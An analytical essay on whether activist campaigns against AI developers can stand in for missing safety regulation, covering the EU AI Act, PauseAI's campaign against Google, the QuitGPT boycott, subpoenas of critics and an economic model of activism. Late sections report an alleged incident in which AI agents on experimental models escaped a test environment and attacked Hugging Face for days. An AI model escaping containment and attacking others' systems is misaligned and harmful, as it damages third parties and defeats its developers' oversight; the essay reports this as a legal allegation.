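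The European Union is further along because it has the kind of regulator that the United States lacks. Its AI Act became law in 2024 and has imposed duties on the makers of general-purpose models since August 2025. From August 2026, the Act lets the European Commission's AI Office demand documents, evaluate models and seek fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover. A company with a turnover of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million, compared with $1 million for a violation in California.

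Companies and governments also fought over the European rules. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy, which had their own AI start-ups to protect, tried to replace the binding duties on these models with voluntary codes, but the duties survived. In 2025 Meta refused to sign the code of practice that explains how to meet them. The powers in the European rules give companies a strong reason to win over the officials who use them. Companies have much less to gain from befriending the Californian office that collects incident reports, because it cannot stop a release.

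## Can pressure campaigns stand in for missing AI safety rules?

No American agency approves powerful AI models before their release, so campaigns against the developers have no captured regulator to correct. They would have to do the job of rules that lawmakers have weakened, delayed or not yet written. The hope that they can do it rests on five claims:

1. Lobbying blocks or weakens safety laws.
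2. Campaigns can cost AI developers enough to change their conduct.
3. Activists can tell dangerous conduct from safe conduct.
4. Developers keep the concessions that campaigns win, and the concessions cover the companies that matter.
5. Campaigns do not make safety laws less likely.

What happened to the American bills supports the claim about lobbying, at least the part about it weakening legislation. The evidence for the other claims comes from a handful of campaigns in 2025 and 2026.

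### What campaigns have won

In Daubanes and Rochet's model, activists who want to stop a project must be able to threaten damage of up to twice its profit. The same reasoning applies to smaller demands. If publishing a safety report would cost a developer $1 million in staff time and added scrutiny, activists would need to threaten up to $2 million in damage. If holding back a model would cost the developer $1 billion in earnings, they would need to threaten up to $2 billion. Small groups should therefore be able to get safety reports published, but not to delay models.

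At a summit in Seoul in 2024, Google and 15 other companies promised to assess their models' risks before release and to explain what part outsiders such as governments had played. On 25 March 2025, Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public without publishing anything about safety tests. PauseAI, a group that wants a worldwide halt to the development of more powerful AI, campaigned for a safety report. According to PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a Google manager explained on 3 April that the release was only "experimental". On 16 April the company published a short report that didn't mention outside testers, and on 28 April it added that there had been some, without naming them.

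PauseAI called a protest for 30 June and in August published a letter signed by 60 British lawmakers. The lawmakers demanded that Google count a model as deployed once the public can use it, publish safety evaluations on a fixed timetable, and name the agencies and outside testers involved, with dates (Nolan 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). Google replied that it was already keeping its promises.

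Google's conduct did change. According to *One year of PauseAI UK*, the British branch's own account, Google had not given the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before release. It did so for Gemini 3 Pro, a couple of months after the letter. In December, Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, expanded its work with the institute beyond testing to include joint research (Google DeepMind, 2025).

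The press deserves much of the credit for the first report. Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) exposed the omission on 9 April, and Google published the six-page report a week later, before PauseAI's protest. The institute's early access is better evidence that the campaign had an effect, because it came after the letter. But the European Union's rules for makers of general-purpose models had also taken effect that August, which gave Google a legal reason to test and document its next model more carefully.

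Google has met the lawmakers' demands only in part. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) refers to the outside testers as "third party evaluator(s)", and they tested an earlier version of the model. Google showed Gemini 4 Argon to a small group of cybersecurity partners on 30 September 2026, according to Mills (2026) in *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*, and the model's safety report is dated October. That order doesn't break the lawmakers' timetable, because their definition of deployment excludes releases to a few partners.

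Other groups won a concession worth far more to the company involved. OpenAI began as a non-profit, and in 2024 it planned to free its business from the non-profit's control. Opponents included Encode, which works on AI law, and the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies and wrote a 50-page report on OpenAI's history. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the non-profit would stay in control, and in October it reached a deal with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that let a milder restructuring go ahead.

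The campaign against OpenAI's plan was mostly public politics. The groups appealed to two attorneys general, who supervise charities and could have gone to court to stop the plan. By the model's reasoning, a few small groups could never have threatened OpenAI with enough damage to win. Elon Musk, who owned a rival developer, was also suing OpenAI at the time, and it is hard to say how the attorneys general would have acted without the critics.

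A year later, some of the critics published the *OpenAI Report Card*, which concedes that OpenAI met the minimum terms on non-profit control but not their intent. The deal required the non-profit to add one director who did not also sit on the company's board. OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. Nine of the non-profit's 11 directors still sit on both boards. OpenAI kept this narrow promise, which it had made in a signed agreement with a public official.

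The QuitGPT boycott threatened sales. TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* reports that the organisers objected to OpenAI's government contracts and to donations by its president, Greg Brockman, in support of Donald Trump. The boycott began in January 2026 and grew quickly around the start of March, after the Trump administration rejected terms that Anthropic wanted in a Pentagon contract and OpenAI made its own deal within hours. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*, American users then removed the ChatGPT app at almost four times the usual rate, and downloads fell by 13 percent.

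MediaPost's *QuitGPT Is a Real Protest* repeats the organisers' claim that 1.5 million people cancelled paid subscriptions. If each paid the standard $20 a month, OpenAI would lose $360 million a year, enough to make it give up any practice worth less. But the number comes from the organisers, and some of those customers may have come back. The campaign also benefited from a quarrel with the Pentagon, which a small group can't create whenever it needs one.

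OpenAI's chief executive defended the contract, saying that it contained "technical safeguards". That claim fed the boycott, according to Fox 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026). Brockman later withdrew his planned second gift to Leading the Future, but the staff revolt was part of the reason, and the boycott had started over different donations.

Customers who boycotted OpenAI could switch to a competitor, and Anthropic's app rose from 131st place in Apple's App Store at the end of January to first. The alternative made the boycott more expensive for OpenAI, and a boycott like this could reward a developer that behaves better than its rivals. But it can't do much about a danger that all the developers share, since the customers only moved from one maker of powerful AI to another.

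### Who keeps promises, and who never made them

The Midas Project (2025) found that, as of February 2025, most of the 16 companies, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not fully kept their Seoul promises. Companies also decide for themselves what a promise covers. Nolan reports that OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, arguing that the model was not at the frontier.

The campaigns also reached some developers more easily than others. ChatGPT's subscribers could switch to Claude as easily as German motorists could avoid Shell, but consumers have no subscription to cancel when a developer gives its model away for anyone to download. A developer that sells mainly to other businesses, or mainly in another country, has little to fear from British lawmakers or American consumers. If only the careful companies give way, the concessions may cover the developers that needed them least.

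In September 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow the safety plans they publish. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for losing control of a model, and that the group says OpenAI released its Astra models without them. A year earlier, breaking such a commitment would only have been embarrassing. Now the group can make a legal complaint, and the state gets outside monitoring without paying for it.

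### What outsiders can know

Tenants can smell solvent vapour and inspectors can measure it, but the dangers of an AI model mostly show up in tests that its developer runs in private, and sometimes the developer misses them. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that in July 2026 hundreds of AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned of this only days later, when Hugging Face told it.

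No campaign group could have known about those agents. The timetable that the British lawmakers wanted from Google wouldn't have covered them either, because it starts when the public gets access to an AI model. The case also counts against the theoretical model's assumption that a regulator sees a project's harm without error. An honest AI regulator would make mistakes too, so the gap between regulators and activists is probably smaller than in the running example.

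Activists do know more than they did. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro was six pages long in April 2025, while its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is more than 90 pages long and has separate sections on outside testing for weapons risks, hacking and manipulation. Length proves little, since the company decides what to include, but groups that used to complain about a missing report can now look for gaps in a published one.

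Outside testers see more than activists do, but the company sets the terms. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) found that OpenAI gave no outside tester more than three weeks of continuous access before releasing GPT-5, though some testers could use versions without safety filters. How useful such tests are to activists depends on what becomes public. Google wrote that the outside results on Gemini 3 Pro agreed with its own, but readers can't check this claim without knowing who the testers were.

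Employees know the most about risks at AI companies. SB 53 protects those who report serious dangers to the authorities or to managers, but not those who go to a campaign group. The law may therefore help the attorney general learn of problems without helping activists do so.

Good information also helps a group only if it would change what the group does. PauseAI UK's main goal is a global halt, and it writes that the letter about Google's promises helped to "establish our voice in British AI policy". Rice similarly criticised Greenpeace for campaigning on fears about oil while objecting to all dumping at sea. But PauseAI's demand was at least based on facts, since Google had published its report late and left out the testers. The group also wants an international agency to decide when developers can safely build more powerful systems, so it might accept the approval of a regulator it trusted.

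Daubanes and Rochet expect activist groups to become less radical over time, because they have to compete for a wider public. Their example is the Environmental Defense Fund, which hired economists in 1975 and now has more than a million members. PauseAI UK is trying to avoid this, and believes that having its main demand in its name protects it from the temptation to water that demand down.

### Subpoenas for the critics

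On the evening of 19 August 2025, a man came to the home of Tyler Johnston, the founder and only employee of the Midas Project, with an OpenAI subpoena, a legal order to hand over evidence (Field 2025, *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*). A sheriff's deputy delivered another to Nathan Calvin of Encode as he sat down to dinner. By October, at least seven non-profits that had criticised OpenAI had received subpoenas, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025).

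OpenAI attributed the subpoenas to its legal battle with Musk. In The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, says that Encode had sided with Musk and that OpenAI wanted to find out about conflicts of interest and ties to competitors. He adds that having a deputy deliver a subpoena is standard procedure. OpenAI had some reason for suspicion, because companies do pay non-profits to speak for them, and a competitor would gain from OpenAI's troubles.

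OpenAI also asked the Midas Project for its communications with journalists and lawmakers. It asked Calvin for his private messages about SB 53, according to his statement in thezvi's blog post *OpenAI #15*. A list of donors would have answered the question about competitors' money, and messages about a safety bill have no obvious bearing on Musk's lawsuit.

In the model, such subpoenas raise γ, the cost of campaigning. If γ doubled from 0.2 to 0.4 for the activists in the running example, they would stop 60 percent of bad projects instead of 73 percent at σ = 10. The effect on a group with one employee could be much larger, since he can't study a developer's reports while answering its lawyers. Daubanes and Rochet add that the law gives activists weak protection in most countries, where even a peaceful call for a boycott may break rules against defamation or refusal to deal.

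The subpoenas didn't silence these groups. Calvin kept quiet for a while so as not to distract from SB 53, then told his story after the governor signed it. The Midas Project was still accusing OpenAI a year later, and the national press had covered both. But if other groups decided not to criticise OpenAI after reading about the deputy at dinner, nobody would know.

### Do the campaigns make laws less likely?

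Most groups that press AI developers also want laws. Encode worked on SB 53 while criticising OpenAI. Several of the British lawmakers who signed PauseAI's letter spoke in a December 2025 parliamentary debate on AI safety that the group helped organise. PauseAI UK is now campaigning for a law on liability for harm caused by AI. In these cases, a dispute with a company gave activists a way to reach lawmakers, and there is no sign that it weakened anyone's demand for regulation.

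The campaigns' demands could make regulation less likely. PauseAI wrote that it wanted to hold Google to its promises both to protect the legitimacy of the international summits and to help future regulation pass. These aims could conflict, because the more reliably companies keep voluntary promises, the weaker the demand for a law may become, as in Malhotra and colleagues' experiments. The White House accord is more likely to weaken that demand than any activist's victory.

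### AI's place in the model

American activists have no regulator's approval to learn from, so they have only their own readings of the harm. The table applies this to the running example, with a project of size 1 and the original activists, who discount profit by 20 percent and have a γ of 0.2.

| Who is watching | Bad projects stopped | Good projects stopped | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
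| Nobody | 0% | 0% | 1.8 |
| Activists, σ = 5 | 97% | 1% | 3.85 |
| Activists, σ = 10 | 73% | 7% | 2.86 |
| Activists, σ = 20 | 37% | 8% | 1.95 |
| Activists, σ = 30 | 17% | 5% | 1.78 |
| An honest regulator | 100% | 0% | 4.8 |

Well-informed activists are a decent substitute for a regulator, but they can never quite match one, because they have to mobilise each time they want to stop a project, while a regulator only has to refuse permission. Welfare would be 4.0 even if activists made no mistakes. When their information is worse, at σ = 20, they recover only a twentieth of what society loses by having no regulator, and at σ = 30 they do slightly more harm than good. Higher campaign costs also reduce welfare, which at σ = 10 would be 2.28 instead of 2.86 if the cost parameter γ were 0.4.

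Nobody has measured σ for AI. The Hugging Face case suggests that it is high for what happens inside a laboratory, where activists learn little until something goes wrong. It is much lower for whether a company has published a promised report, which anyone can check. Most of the safety concessions that campaigns have won from developers are of this second kind.

A project ten times as large takes ten times the threat to stop, and PauseAI UK's budget is around £100,000 a year. If Congress did create a regulator, larger projects would also give firms more reason to capture it. At σ = 20, a firm with a project of size 1 wouldn't lobby, because activists who distrusted its regulator would stop some of its good projects too. For a project of size 10, lobbying still costs 1.2 but is worth about 5.9. Activists who deterred a small industry from lobbying would fail to deter a large one, even if they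 knew just as much about it.

AI looks like one of the worst industries for activism. Influence costs developers little compared with what they stand to gain, and outsiders can't see much of what they do. Activists deter lobbying least and make the most mistakes under these conditions.

The case against this view is that influence over AI rules may be expensive, now that Anthropic pays to support regulation and voters have turned against data centres. In the example, influence would have to cost almost 4 per unit of bias, about five times the usual 0.8, to deter lobbying for the project of size 10. Opposition from a rich competitor and an angry public might raise the cost that much, at least on questions that divide the companies.

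But if influence is that expensive, lawmakers can pass safety laws despite the lobbying, and campaigns are less needed as a substitute. The argument for campaigns as a substitute is strongest when lobbying is cheap enough to block laws but activists are strong enough to punish developers for it. Activists' strength is still modest. PauseAI UK helped to organise a march of about 300 people in London in February 2026, which it calls the largest protest ever held purely about AI's risks. It reports that attendance doubles roughly every seven months and hopes for a march of a million people, which at that rate would happen around the end of 2032.

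### What only a government can do

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, as ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026) reports. The attorney general is asking for financial penalties and a court order. He is relying on the state's general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, so he did not need a specialised AI regulator to sue. During the case he can also demand internal records and question employees under oath.

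Activists cannot fine AI developers or require them to undergo audits. They can damage a developer's reputation, but unlike a fine, that damage depends on public attention. They can ask one company for an audit, while a law can require audits of every developer above a certain size, including those with no consumer brand to protect.

A lawsuit is limited because it comes after the harm. The state alleges that for weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents were outside the test environment and using other people's computers. An inspector with the right to see the company's records might have noticed those signs in time, but a campaign group would not have known that the tests were taking place.
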